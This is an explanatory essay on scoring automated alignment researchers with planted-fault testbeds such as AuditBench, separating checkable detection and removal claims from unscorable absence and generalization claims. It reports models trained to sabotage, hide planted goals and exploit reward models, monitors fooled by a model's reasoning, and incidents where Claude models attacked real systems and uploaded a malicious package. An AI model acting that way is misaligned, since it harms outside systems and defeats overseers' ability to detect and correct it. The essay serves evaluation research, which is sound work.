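# How far to trust an automated alignment researcher: planted tests and the claims they cannot score

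## Automated alignment researchers, planted testbeds and four kinds of claim

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and to find out where they do not. An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent (a language model that uses software tools to work through a long task by itself) that proposes, runs and reports alignment experiments with little human direction. According to the Transformer article *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, OpenAI's Superalignment team set out in 2023 to build one. Working versions now exist. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a team of them built on Claude models, and *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes another.

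People who receive findings from an automated alignment researcher have to decide how far to believe them. For some findings, testers can help by training a known fault into a model and seeing whether the agent finds or removes it. But the agent will also conclude that a model has no fault, or that a fix will keep working after release, and no planted fault can show that either conclusion is right.

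### What the agents do, and why laboratories want them

In a typical working cycle, such as the one Chen and colleagues automated, the agent first searches the literature for methods that have worked on similar faults. It then proposes a method and writes it up before seeing any results, so that it cannot tailor its reasons to the outcome. Next, it trains the model whose fault it is trying to fix. A separate program tests the trained model and returns a score, which the agent shares along with its code so that other agents can build on the work. In Anthropic's April 2026 project, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues let the agents choose the order of the steps, because prescribed workflows had often made them perform worse in early trials. In both projects, people chose the problem and the measure of success.

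Laboratories want such agents partly because they have more ideas than researchers to try them. Wen and colleagues describe progress in alignment as "bottlenecked by human researchers", since time people spend on well-specified problems is time away from vaguer questions that need human judgement more. An hour of one agent's work in their project cost about $22, including computing, and a laboratory can run many agents at once. Anthropic argued in August 2026 that automating alignment research matters more as AI systems begin to build their own successors, because safety research has to keep up. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a critical paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a possible future in which each generation of agents does the research on which people base their trust in the next, and people hand over a larger share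 of the work each time.

So far the agents have done best on problems that come with a score. Anthropic chose its April problem because it had a single objective measure of success, and conceded that most alignment problems are much less neat. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) argues that designing and running experiments is the most obvious fit for the abilities AI systems are now acquiring. He considers conceptual work, including the choice of what to measure, harder to automate because it gives no verifiable signal of progress.

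### How testers plant a behaviour

A claim that a model has a certain fault can be scored only if someone knows whether the model has it. For ordinary models, nobody knows for certain. A model that passes every test for deception may be honest, or it may deceive in situations the tests don't cover, and the results would look the same either way. When misalignment occurs naturally, the truth is often unknown and other influences are hard to hold constant, which *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives as a reason for working with faults that researchers have induced themselves.

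A plant, or planted behaviour, is a fault that testers deliberately train into a model so that they know it is there. (Researchers often call the resulting model a "model organism", by analogy with the laboratory mouse.) The testers continue training an existing model on material made for the purpose. One method uses conversations in which an assistant displays the behaviour, mixed with ordinary conversations so that the model stays normal elsewhere. Another uses invented documents, such as reports of evaluations that never took place, which describe a model with a certain name as having the behaviour. The trained model then shows the behaviour when testers address it by that name. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used both methods to build a public collection of planted models.

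A plant can also arise as a side effect of training data that looks harmless. In one case from *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, the researchers trained a model on arithmetic problems in which the user always proposes the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirms it. They then tested the model with users who proposed wrong answers, such as 8 for the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 (it is 6). If the model confirms these answers too, it has learned to agree with the user instead of checking the arithmetic.

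A model with a newly planted behaviour will often reveal it when asked, which makes the test too easy and unlike the case that worries people most, a model that hides its faults. Testers can therefore collect the prompts that lead the model to reveal the behaviour, rewrite its answers so that they don't, and train it further on the rewritten answers. They also need to confirm that the model has learned the behaviour, by comparing how often it and the original model show the behaviour in situations likely to elicit it.

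This gives the testers a testbed, a set of models or tasks with known answers that they can use to score a researcher or a method. The suite is the collection of planted models or benchmarks in use at a given time. A good suite also includes clean models, which have nothing planted in them, to measure false alarms. Without them, an agent that reported a fault in every model would look very capable.

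The answer key covers only what the testers planted. Testers who planted flattery in a model know it is there, but the model may also have behaviors they don't know about, left over from its original training or introduced by accident during the planting. Even a "clean" model may have unknown behaviors, since "clean" means only that nobody planted anything in it.

### Four claims in one report

Suppose testers plant flattery in a model, M, and give M to an automated alignment researcher without saying what they planted. The researcher investigates, retrains M and reports four conclusions. Each conclusion is a different type of claim, and the rest of the discussion depends on these four types.

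| Conclusion in the report | Type of claim | General form | Can the testers mark it from the plant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Model M flatters users." | Detection claim | This model has behaviour X | Yes, right or wrong |
| "Our training removed the flattery." | Removal claim | This training reduced or removed behaviour X | Yes, for the situations they test |
| "M has no other hidden goal." | Absence claim | This model has no behaviour of kind X | Sometimes wrong, never right |
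| "The fix will hold in the next model." | Generalization claim | This result will also hold for other models, settings or deployment | No |

The detection claim is the simplest to score. The testers compare the agent's answer with what they planted. To score the removal claim, they give M the same flattery-provoking prompts before and after the agent trains it and compare how often it flatters. They know which prompts to use because they planted the behaviour. For familiar faults, they can use a public benchmark instead of planting the fault, although this shows only how the model behaves on the benchmark's questions.

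If the testers had secretly planted a second behaviour in M, such as a hidden loyalty to some government, they could mark the absence claim, "no other hidden goal", as wrong. They can never mark it as right, because they know only what they planted. The claim also raises a conceptual difficulty of the kind Cotton-Barratt has in mind, because somebody has to decide what would count as a hidden goal before anybody can look for one, and no experiment settles that.

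The generalization claim concerns a model that does not exist when the agent writes its report. Testers would be wise to try the fix on other existing models, but each trial gives them only another removal claim about an existing model and leaves open whether the fix will work on the next one. When Anthropic tried the most effective method from its April project on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, it found no statistically significant improvement, although the method had done very well on the small open models where the agents developed it. Anthropic cautioned that it had tried only one idea with a simple way of scoring. It also noted that its agents tend to exploit features specific to the models and datasets they are given, which is a reason to expect more such results.

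### Record and credit

A researcher's record is its scored results so far, kept separately for each type of claim. A made-up example shows why the separation matters. An agent examines 40 models, 30 with a planted behaviour and 10 clean. It correctly names the plant in 24 models and raises a false alarm on 2 clean ones. Its recall, the share of planted behaviours it finds, is 24 out of 30, or 80%, and 24 of its 26 detection claims are right, or 92%. It reports nothing about the other 14 models, but 6 of them have a plant. Reading its silence as "no plant here" would therefore be right for only 8 of the 14, or 57%, and "no hidden goal" is a much broader claim than "no plant here".

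A researcher's record gives credit to its next claim, and "credit" here has two senses. The first is the probability that the claim is right. Given the record above, a reader might put the chance that the agent's next detection claim is right at around 92%, as long as the next model comes from a similar mix. The second is the amount of checking that people skip because of that probability. If a laboratory used to repeat the experiments behind every detection claim and now repeats them for one claim in four, it skips three checks out of every four.

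A laboratory can trust a claim in one of these senses without trusting it in the other. It may believe a claim at 92% and still check it in full, because a mistake would have serious consequences. It may also stop checking because there is too much to check, without having settled on a probability. This second danger is a practical one, as Chen and colleagues note that their agents produced far more methods than a person could check by re-running them. Trust in the sense of skipping checks is hard to apply to an absence claim, because there is no complete check to skip. People can either search a little longer or act on the claim.

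A record can also become less reliable once developers tune their agents to do well on a particular suite, because the score may stop reflecting the skill it was meant to measure. This is the Goodhart effect, which can affect any measure that people optimize. One remedy is rotation, or replacing used planted models with unseen ones on a schedule. Rotation can keep the record reliable for detection claims, but it does not extend the record to absence claims.

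### What release decisions rest on

Before releasing a model, developers need to know more than which faults somebody found and fixed. The programme that Bowkis and colleagues describe ultimately produces an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys the model. The estimate is a quantified absence claim, and nobody can verify it by giving a powerful system the chance to do serious harm and watching what it does.

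Release documents already contain claims of this kind. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, written for the model's launch, argues that the model has no dangerous coherent misaligned goals, meaning goals it would pursue consistently across many situations. The report supports this partly with the generalization claim that Opus 4.6 is similar enough to its predecessor, Opus 4.5, that the reassuring experience with the earlier model should carry over. Anthropic added that it could not use this argument to vouch for all its future models in advance. In a later risk document, Anthropic said it believed that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, also had no dangerous coherent goals. But it gave the argument from earlier models less weight this time because the gap in capability was so wide, as Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reported.

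Anthropic presented these conclusions as its own, but AI systems supplied some of the evidence. For the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic wanted to show that its training environments, the tasks on which the model practises for reward, do not encourage power-seeking. It had Claude Opus 4.5 examine each environment and rate the danger from 0 to 100. Apart from a few environments where the grader failed to run, none scored above 18. Anthropic acknowledged that it knew of no satisfactory definition of a "narrow" environment to check against, so there were no known correct answers to compare the ratings with. By July 2026, Anthropic was introducing Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date, as measured by an automated behavioural audit.

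An automated alignment researcher thus builds its record on detection and removal claims, while the people who decide on a release often need absence and generalization claims. Transfer means letting a record on scored claims raise trust in types of claim that have never been scored. The central question is how much transfer, if any, a good record justifies. There is currently no accepted standard for deciding this. The alignment researchers Transformer asked knew of no public benchmark for whether a model is aligned enough to do safety research independently, and of no consensus on what would be good enough.

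## Sorting a report's claims by what could check them

A report from an automated alignment researcher usually mixes claims that testers can score with claims that nobody can, sometimes in the same sentence. A reader has to separate them before asking what the agent's record is worth, first by breaking the report into single claims and then by asking four questions about each one.

A single claim is one that could be wrong while everything around it is right. "Our training removed the flattery without harming the model" contains at least two claims, because the training might have removed the flattery but made the model worse at arithmetic. A sentence can often be split into separate claims at words like "because", "without", "all" and "still".

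### Four questions for each claim

1. Does a known answer exist?
2. Who holds it?
3. When would it arrive?
4. Is finding out safe?

A known answer is a fact that someone can establish without relying on the agent's report, such as the testers' list of what they planted. A score can be mistaken for a known answer to a broader question than the one it measures. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, lists the alignment of production models among the problems on which progress is now measurable, because his employer, Anthropic, can run automated audits. In an audit, one model tries to get the model under test to misbehave and another model grades the transcript. The score shows how the model behaved in those scenarios, but there is no known answer to whether the model is aligned. Leike calls the audit very imperfect but the best metric so far. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment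 of four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organisations' systems during security tests. It conceded that its audits before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe.

Someone other than the agent has to hold the answer, and the agent must have no way to reach it. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the blog version of a study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes agents that never saw the separate evaluator's test questions. One benchmark stayed hidden altogether, and the operating system blocked access to its data. It also matters whether the holder relies on the agent's own account of events. A new set of monitors that Anthropic tried on the incident transcripts missed the most worrying case, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the attack as happening in a simulation.

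An answer about whether a claim is true can inform the release decision only if it arrives before that decision is made. A later answer can still go into the agent's record, provided someone wrote the claim down precisely enough to mark it right or wrong.

The question about safety comes from *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026), a note that a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute wrote for his colleagues. It describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients is a direct test, but they may die if it fails. Testing it in a petri dish is safe, but the result may not carry over to people. For commercial skills, there are many steps between these extremes. A developer could train an AI system to increase the value of a virtual trading wallet, then a real one, then a whole company. The financial and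 legal risks grow at each step, but the developer would probably survive several mistakes.

Griffin raises the possibility that alignment has no tasks with both fairly safe and fairly direct feedback where they matter most. The direct test is to release a dangerous system, and the safe substitutes, such as asking human evaluators whether the research looks good, are indirect enough to mislead. He leaves open whether researchers can find such tasks, and suggests that the answer depends partly on how much they can learn about superhuman models from research on today's models.

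A test that looks safe can also be unsafe. In the incidents that Anthropic assessed, Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and 15 outside systems installed it. A "yes" to the fourth question therefore depends on whether the test environment is isolated.

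### The report on model M, sorted

The agent drew four conclusions about model M. The detection claim doesn't need to be split, and splitting the other three brings the total to seven single claims.

| Single claim | Does a known answer exist? | Who holds it? | When would it arrive? | Is finding out safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M flatters users | Yes | The testers, who planted it | At once | Yes |
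| After training, M flatters less on the testers' prompts | Yes | The testers, once they run the prompts | Within days | Yes |
| After training, M flatters nobody in any situation | No | Nobody | Never in full, though an exception may turn up | Mostly |
| M has no second planted goal | Yes | The testers | At once | Yes |
| M has no hidden goal that nobody planted | No | Nobody | Never in full, though a hidden goal may reveal itself | Not if the goal is dangerous |
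| The same training will reduce flattery on the same prompts in the next model | Not yet | Whoever trains and tests that model | Before its release | Yes |
| The next model will not flatter users after release | Not yet | Its users, in part | After its release | Mostly |

The split changes the verdict on the generalization claim, because testers can score part of that claim after the next model is built and before anyone uses it. They cannot score the claim when the agent files its report, so a laboratory has to keep it on file to score it later.

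The table also shows that two absence claims can carry very different risks. If M still flatters some users, they may notice and the developer can retrain it, whereas the first evidence of a dangerous hidden goal may be the harm M does.

### Claims hidden inside other claims

"Our training removed the flattery" goes beyond what the testers measured, because "removed" implies that none is left. If M flattered on 70 of their 100 prompts before the training and on none afterwards, they can confirm a large reduction. But a model that still flatters on one similar prompt in fifty would get through 100 of them without a slip about 13% of the time (0.98^100). That calculation covers only prompts like the ones the testers used, so it gives no estimate for a long conversation, another language or a user who never asks for an opinion. The record should include the measured drop, which is a removal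 claim, but not the statement that the flattery is gone, which is an absence claim.

Detection claims often include a claim about cause. When Anthropic first disclosed three of its incidents in July 2026, it wrote that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. The attacks themselves were well established, but the explanation relied on what the models had written in their reasoning. Anthropic withdrew the explanation in September, conceding that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis alone.

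Anthropic's later experiments show how much of a causal claim testers can check. They restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A different model, Claude Opus 4.7, had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it, the model went ahead significantly less often. This gives testers a known answer to whether clues about authorisation change how often Opus 4.7 attacks. They have no answer key for what Mythos 5 "really believed", and Anthropic describes the evidence from inside the model as weak.

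When testers plant a behaviour, they also know which training material produced it. They could therefore score an agent's claim that M flatters because of a certain kind of training conversation, but not its account of how the flattery works inside M.

A claim that something is absent can also be checked in part against known answers. Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but that search missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This two-stage scan found all four known incidents and no others as severe. The known incidents worked like plants, since Anthropic could check whether the scan caught them. But with only four, a scan that catches 70% of such incidents would still find them all about a quarter of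 the time. Anthropic also already knew about these four when it designed the scan. And the first stage would have missed any incident whose transcript showed no sign of internet access.

A generalization claim can be checked right away only if the new setting already exists. Chen and colleagues got immediate answers when they tested their agents' methods on the hidden benchmark and on larger models. Claims about deployment are harder to test. After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 scenario, in which Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%. The simulation measured this improvement, but it is unclear whether it would carry over to the real internet, because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

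### Rewriting a broad claim so that testers can score it

A broad claim can be scored once someone specifies the model, the behaviour, the situations, the measure and the comparison. The rewritten claim is weaker, so whoever rewrites it should also record what it no longer covers.

One example is the claim that automated researchers can fix deception in language models. Anthropic reported that its agents closed 85% of the "deception safety gap". Based on the details from Chen and colleagues, this means roughly that the best of about 150 methods closed 85% of the gap between the original model's benchmark scores and perfect scores in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. The benchmarks define deception as stating under pressure something the model privately knows to be false. The method left 15% of the gap, so it did not eliminate deception even on these benchmarks. The number of methods matters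 because, as Chen and colleagues point out, picking the highest of many noisy scores makes the result look better than it is. The definition also excludes a model that misleads by leaving things out or lies when nobody is pressing it.

Names of behaviours need particular care. The study defines sycophancy as caving to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth. A model could stop doing that and still praise every poem its users send it, which is closer to the flattery in model M. A reader who sees "sycophancy reduced" might reasonably assume the result covers both.

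Anthropic also wrote in its summary that the methods worked in simulated audits, on models up to 4.7 times larger, and "without degrading capabilities". In the fuller account, the audits ran for one, three or five turns and showed an improvement for almost every combination of fault and length. The larger models ranged from 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals. The claim about capabilities is an absence claim, and the check behind it could rule out a clear drop on three benchmarks but could not show that the training did no harm. The summary isn't false, but an agent should get credit for the fuller version, and nobody has yet scored the difference between the two.

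The claim "M has no other hidden goal" can be treated the same way. A bounded version might be that the agent searched for 30 hours with a given set of tools and found no second goal, and that the same search had found 24 of 30 planted behaviours in other models. Testers can check every part of that. But it doesn't cover goals that differ from the plants in ways that make them harder to find, which are the kind a developer would worry about most. The report should keep the unbounded part as a separate claim, marked as unscored, because otherwise readers will see only well-supported claims and may not notice that the question behind the release decision is still open.

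### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

The four questions sort claims, and Bowkis and colleagues at the AI Security Institute use related terms to sort the tasks that produce them. They place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, an idea they take from Leike. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether the result meets them. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result, as they often do about what a research paper implies.

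Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check. People can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they would struggle to write down the rule they use. Bowkis and colleagues reserve the term "hard-to-supervise" for fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, so that asking more people may only repeat the same mistake. Their example is the luminiferous aether. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through this medium, although they had little evidence for it. Experiments eventually corrected them, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on the same process, because alignment lacks safe feedback.

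The LessWrong series *Benchmarking Real Work* distinguishes fuzzy tasks whose goal is unclear from those whose goal is clear but hard to check. Rewriting a claim with a better definition helps when the goal is unclear, as with "sycophancy", but doesn't make a clear goal easier to check. The claim "no hidden goal" is both unclear and hard to check.

Working out what is wrong with an unfamiliar model is a fuzzy task that relies on hunches about where to look, but testers can give it a crisp answer by planting a fault. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two further sources of known answers. One is research completed after the agent's training data ends, so that the agent has to reach a conclusion that others already know. The other is work that a specialist can judge easily and a non-specialist can't, which lets researchers test whether a method of checking helps the non-specialist reach the specialist's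 verdict.

*Benchmarking Real Work* lists human grading as one gold standard for fuzzy tasks, for example asking a software project's maintainers whether they would accept an AI-written change. An expert panel can supply the correct answer this way when human judgement is reliable, but on a hard-to-supervise task its members might agree only because they share a bias. Leike concedes that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, even though much of its research on supervising difficult work focused on them.

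Many claims fall between those a single score can check and those that rest on judgement alone. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a number. Much of the rest resembles ordinary experimental science, in which researchers argue about what a result means but can settle many of the arguments with another experiment. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating this work, since people have a good record of evaluating it. Like Cotton-Barratt, he is more worried about conceptual research, where people never get to see the answer. His distinction suggests that researchers can test a claim with no answer key by predicting what else would be true if the claim were right, then scoring that prediction. They must still judge how far the score supports the original claim.

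### The objection that judgement is everywhere

Sorting assumes that people can separate the checkable parts of a report from the parts that rest on judgement. Pfau, a co-author of the Bowkis paper, disputes this in a response to Leike's essay. An agent that writes the code for an experiment makes dozens of small judgement calls, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention. These are spread throughout the work, so a reviewer can't inspect them separately, and there are too many to double-check.

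Bowkis and colleagues make the same point about automated red teaming, in which an agent tries to provoke bad behaviour from a model. The agent has to choose which behaviours to look for, build the situation, interpret what the model does and decide how to present it, so the task is less clear-cut than it looks. They imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the purpose of the test to the model and makes the result worthless even though the code runs perfectly. Splitting the work into smaller pieces doesn't remove the problem, because some pieces still require judgements on which experts disagree, such as how relevant an experiment on a planted model is to the next real one. They still think splitting helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but consider it an open question how often that is true.

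The objection is weakest against detection claims about planted models, because the testers mark the agent's conclusion and don't need to inspect the judgement calls that led to it. If a revealing file name caused M to behave well during the test, the agent would miss the plant and be marked wrong. But when the agent makes the same mistake on an ordinary model, nobody will mark it wrong, and its report will be falsely reassuring.

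A claim that a behaviour such as flattery has been removed can be scored only if someone other than the agent chose the measure. The testers still use judgement in deciding which prompts count as flattery, but the agent cannot bias those decisions in its own favour. If the agent designed the test, ran it and interpreted the result, there is nothing independent to check the claim against, however exact the number looks. Testers should then treat the claim as unscored until they have repeated the measurement with their own test.

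The objection is right about absence claims and claims about deployment. The bounded parts of these claims can be scored against an answer key, but a judgement about how much evidence they provide about the rest cannot.

Sorting also takes judgement, and two careful readers may disagree about where one claim ends or whether a set of prompts is a fair sample of flattery. A laboratory can have two people sort the same report independently, then put every claim they disagree about in the unscored group. This will leave some checkable claims out of the record, but that is a less serious mistake than giving an agent credit for a claim nobody has checked.

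## Scoring detection claims on models with planted behaviours

The value of a score on detection claims depends on which models the testers planted behaviours in, what they told the agent and whether they included any clean models. AuditBench, the model collection that Sheshadri and colleagues released in early 2026, shows how much each of these matters. Several other research groups have since tested their own methods on it.

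### AuditBench

AuditBench consists of 56 models, all made from the open model Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours. Some, such as flattery and self-promotion, show up in ordinary conversation, while others appear only in particular circumstances. One model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and normal feedback to everyone else. Another hides messages about AI welfare in its output, but only when the context suggests it is producing training data.

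Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour by both of the methods described earlier, using 3,000 demonstrations and 3,000 ordinary conversations for one set of models and 40,000 invented documents for the other. They then trained the models not to confess, using either supervised fine-tuning, which shows the model only evasive answers to imitate, or Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which also shows it confessions marked as answers to avoid. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two planting methods and the two kinds of training against confession produced 56 models.

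This last step, KTO, reduced the share of test prompts on which the models confessed from about 51% to about 2% for those trained on documents, and from about 9% to about 1% for those trained on demonstrations, according to Sheshadri and colleagues.

The agent that investigates these models runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questions the target, keeps a log and writes up candidate behaviours until it has produced 25,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often words or parts of words). It then cuts its list to at most ten guesses. Another model compares the guesses with the answer key and counts the run as a success if any of them describes the planted behaviour. Vague guesses such as "the model is biased" do not count. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each target with each of 13 sets of tools, a total of 896 runs per set.

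The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with plain chat and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool drops the chat format and has the target continue raw text, such as the first words of an internal memo. A helper model writes 20 or 100 of these openings at a time, and the agent receives all the continuations. When the agent had to write the openings itself, it did no better than with plain chat, and in two thirds of those runs it never used the tool.

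The 58.0% averages very different results. On models trained on documents, the agent with this tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs after supervised fine-tuning and 82.6% after KTO. The four groups of models are the same size, so its average on models trained on demonstrations must have been about 31%. Sheshadri and colleagues describe the gains on demonstration-trained models as modest, and the gains largely disappeared on those trained with KTO. In that group, the agent did worse with nine of the twelve added tools than with plain chat, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The likely reason is that a model trained on documents about itself will reproduce some of that material when it continues a document, while a model trained on conversations has no such text to reproduce.

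Results also varied a lot by behaviour. With plain chat, the agent identified excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs but deference to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. Sheshadri and colleagues then gave it transcripts from Petri, an automated tool that puts a model through many test scenarios. Its score rose to 41 on deference but fell to 37 on concern for animals, partly because it spent its time following up leads from the transcripts instead of exploring. A score therefore applies only to an agent with a particular set of tools, and a laboratory that adds a tool, even a good one, needs to score the agent again.

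### When the plant is at fault

A miss should count against the agent only if the behaviour was there to find. Sheshadri and colleagues tested each of their 56 models in 50 scenarios and found that every one showed its planted behaviour more often than the original Llama model did. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter check to smaller versions of the suite based on another open model, Qwen3-14B. Under two conditions set in advance, the planted model had to show the behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts designed to trigger it, and had to do so more often than ordinary Qwen3-14B by a margin whose 95% interval lay entirely above 20 percentage points. Only 7 of the 13 models checked met both conditions. The six that did not included the models planted with flattery, deference to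 users and secret loyalty to Russia.

Some of these failures may come from the check itself. AuditBench defines flattery as praise that is sensible and appropriate, whereas the grader that Kane and colleagues used looked for unwarranted praise of poor work. The check also provides no direct evidence about the larger Llama models behind the 35.5% and 58.0%. But it shows that scores can depend heavily on the answer key. An agent that named the behaviour in the seven clear cases and missed the other six would score 54% if testers counted all 13 models and 100% if they counted only the seven.

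Testers should therefore confirm each plant, and set the rule for excluding weak ones, before the agent sees the model. If they drop a model after the agent has missed its plant, they inflate the score. A very strict rule makes the suite easier, because it removes the faint behaviours that are hardest to find.

### What a suite without clean models cannot measure

All 56 AuditBench models have a planted behaviour. The agent's instructions tell it that a behaviour has been planted, and a recurring message urges it to keep searching even if it is certain it has found the answer. The 35.5% and 58.0% therefore measure recall, with up to ten guesses allowed. They don't show what the agent would report about a model with nothing planted in it, though with those instructions it would very probably report something.

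Most of the agent's guesses are wrong even when there is something to find. If every run contains ten guesses and a successful run has one match, a 58.0% success rate means that only about one guess in 17 matches the planted behaviour. This scoring is acceptable for comparing tools, which is what Sheshadri and colleagues built the suite to do, but it would be a poor basis for trusting an agent's next detection claim, because in practice somebody has to investigate every guess.

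There are signs that false alarms would be common. One of the tools adjusts the target's internal activity to push it towards honesty. Models adjusted this way often admitted to misalignment they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. Its success rate fell to 22.3%, well below its rate with plain chat. On a clean model, the same admissions could easily have appeared in the agent's report.

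Clean models make better controls if they have gone through similar training to the planted models without acquiring the fault. If the controls are untouched models, an agent might learn to recognise that a model has been retrained without learning what is wrong with it. Kane and colleagues built five pairs of planted models and controls with similar training. In one pair, the first model stopped warning users about obvious dangers when its instructions indicated that nobody would review its answers, while the second gave the warnings regardless. The researchers tried ten known methods of drawing out the hidden behaviours, and these produced leaks from the planted models and their controls at indistinguishable rates. Without the controls, every leak from a planted model would have looked like a successful detection.

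The instructions also have to change. *Distill to Detect* (2026) reuses the AuditBench agent but tells it only that the target *may* contain a hidden behaviour, so the agent can at least answer that it found nothing. The scoring is also strict, because a report has to name the specific preference, such as a preference for owls.

Some apparent false alarms will turn out to be real faults that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues had a model scan 11,060 of the agent's transcripts for unintended behaviour. In 20.3% of the transcripts they sampled, the target finished its answer and then invented the user's reply. Nearly all of these cases came from models trained with KTO, and the cause was a mistake in the training data. An agent that reported the problem would have been correct but scored nothing. The researchers fixed the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment, so the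 current figure of 35.5% replaces the roughly 37% they published in March. When an agent reports a fault that wasn't planted, testers should investigate it before recording a false alarm.

### Two blind tests with people

In 2025, before AuditBench, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested human auditors. They trained a model to exploit the errors of reward models, the programs that rate a language model's answers during training. To do this, they gave it 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer (*Diff Mining*, 2026), such as that recipes score better if they include chocolate, even when it doesn't belong. They then trained the model to hide its objective. Sheshadri and colleagues report that four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it.

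It is encouraging that three of the four teams succeeded, but they all studied the same model, so we learn little from the result about other faults. The game also cannot be repeated with people who know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using AI agents as players, because they can start each attempt with no memory of the last.

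The score for the same model also depends on what counts as finding a fault. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on, using hundreds of models with known planted behaviours, that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned. They then attached it to a rebuilt version of the reward-model exploiter. The model revealed 16 of its 52 behaviours with the add-on and 2 without it, but it never mentioned that it was trying to score well with reward models. Recall is therefore 31% if the answer key lists the 52 behaviours, but zero if it lists only the hidden objective, so testers have to choose between these answer keys before they start scoring.

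The second test included clean models and came closer to a release decision. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's own work by deleting data, breaking code or giving unhelpful answers. They did not train the models to hide the sabotage. Two other models had no sabotage training. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test transcripts across the five models. Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

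Bowman classified all five models correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for the two benign models. The automated auditor on its own had picked out only one saboteur. It almost always noted the sabotage when summarising individual transcripts, but lost this evidence when it condensed thousands of transcripts into one report. The average scores of the other two saboteurs also looked much like those of the benign models. Bowman found these two by reading the transcripts with the worst scores himself.

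A person working with the agent caught all three saboteurs, while the agent alone caught one. Crediting the agent with the first result would give it credit for Bowman's reading. The agent's score also depended on the choice of clean models. Both benign models generally behaved worse than Anthropic's released version of Claude, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. Treutlein and colleagues note that the agent would have caught all three if it had compared them with the released version.

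Treutlein and colleagues conclude that Anthropic's audit would detect a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage the company. Their test supports this conclusion for open sabotage, but it doesn't cover models that make subtle errors resembling honest mistakes, or that recognise an audit and behave well until it ends. The researchers list both cases as future work.

### From a score to a record

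With so few models, a score can depend heavily on luck, so a record should give an interval with each score. Suppose a laboratory plants behaviours in 50 new models, and the agent makes one guess about each and gets 45 right. Its measured recall is 90%, but an agent with a true recall of 85% could easily do as well by chance.

A common way to calculate the range is the Wilson interval, which Kane and colleagues used for their trigger tests. If *p* is the share found, *n* the number of models and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval, the two ends are

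(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For 45 out of 50, this formula gives about 0.79 to 0.96. Unlike the simpler "plus or minus" margin, it still works when the agent finds everything. The simple margin for 25 out of 25 is zero, as if the agent could never miss.

Now suppose that all five misses were on models trained on demonstrations.

| Models | Plants found | Recall | 95% interval |
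|---|---|---|---|
| All | 45 of 50 | 90% | 0.79 to 0.96 |
| Trained on documents | 25 of 25 | 100% | 0.87 to 1.00 |
| Trained on demonstrations | 20 of 25 | 80% | 0.61 to 0.91 |

If the next model's fault resembles those planted with demonstrations, the evidence is compatible with a recall as low as 61%, even though the interval for the whole suite goes no lower than 79%. The overall figure also depends on the mix of models. With the same agent, AuditBench's best tool would have scored about 71% instead of 58% if three quarters of the models had been trained on documents.

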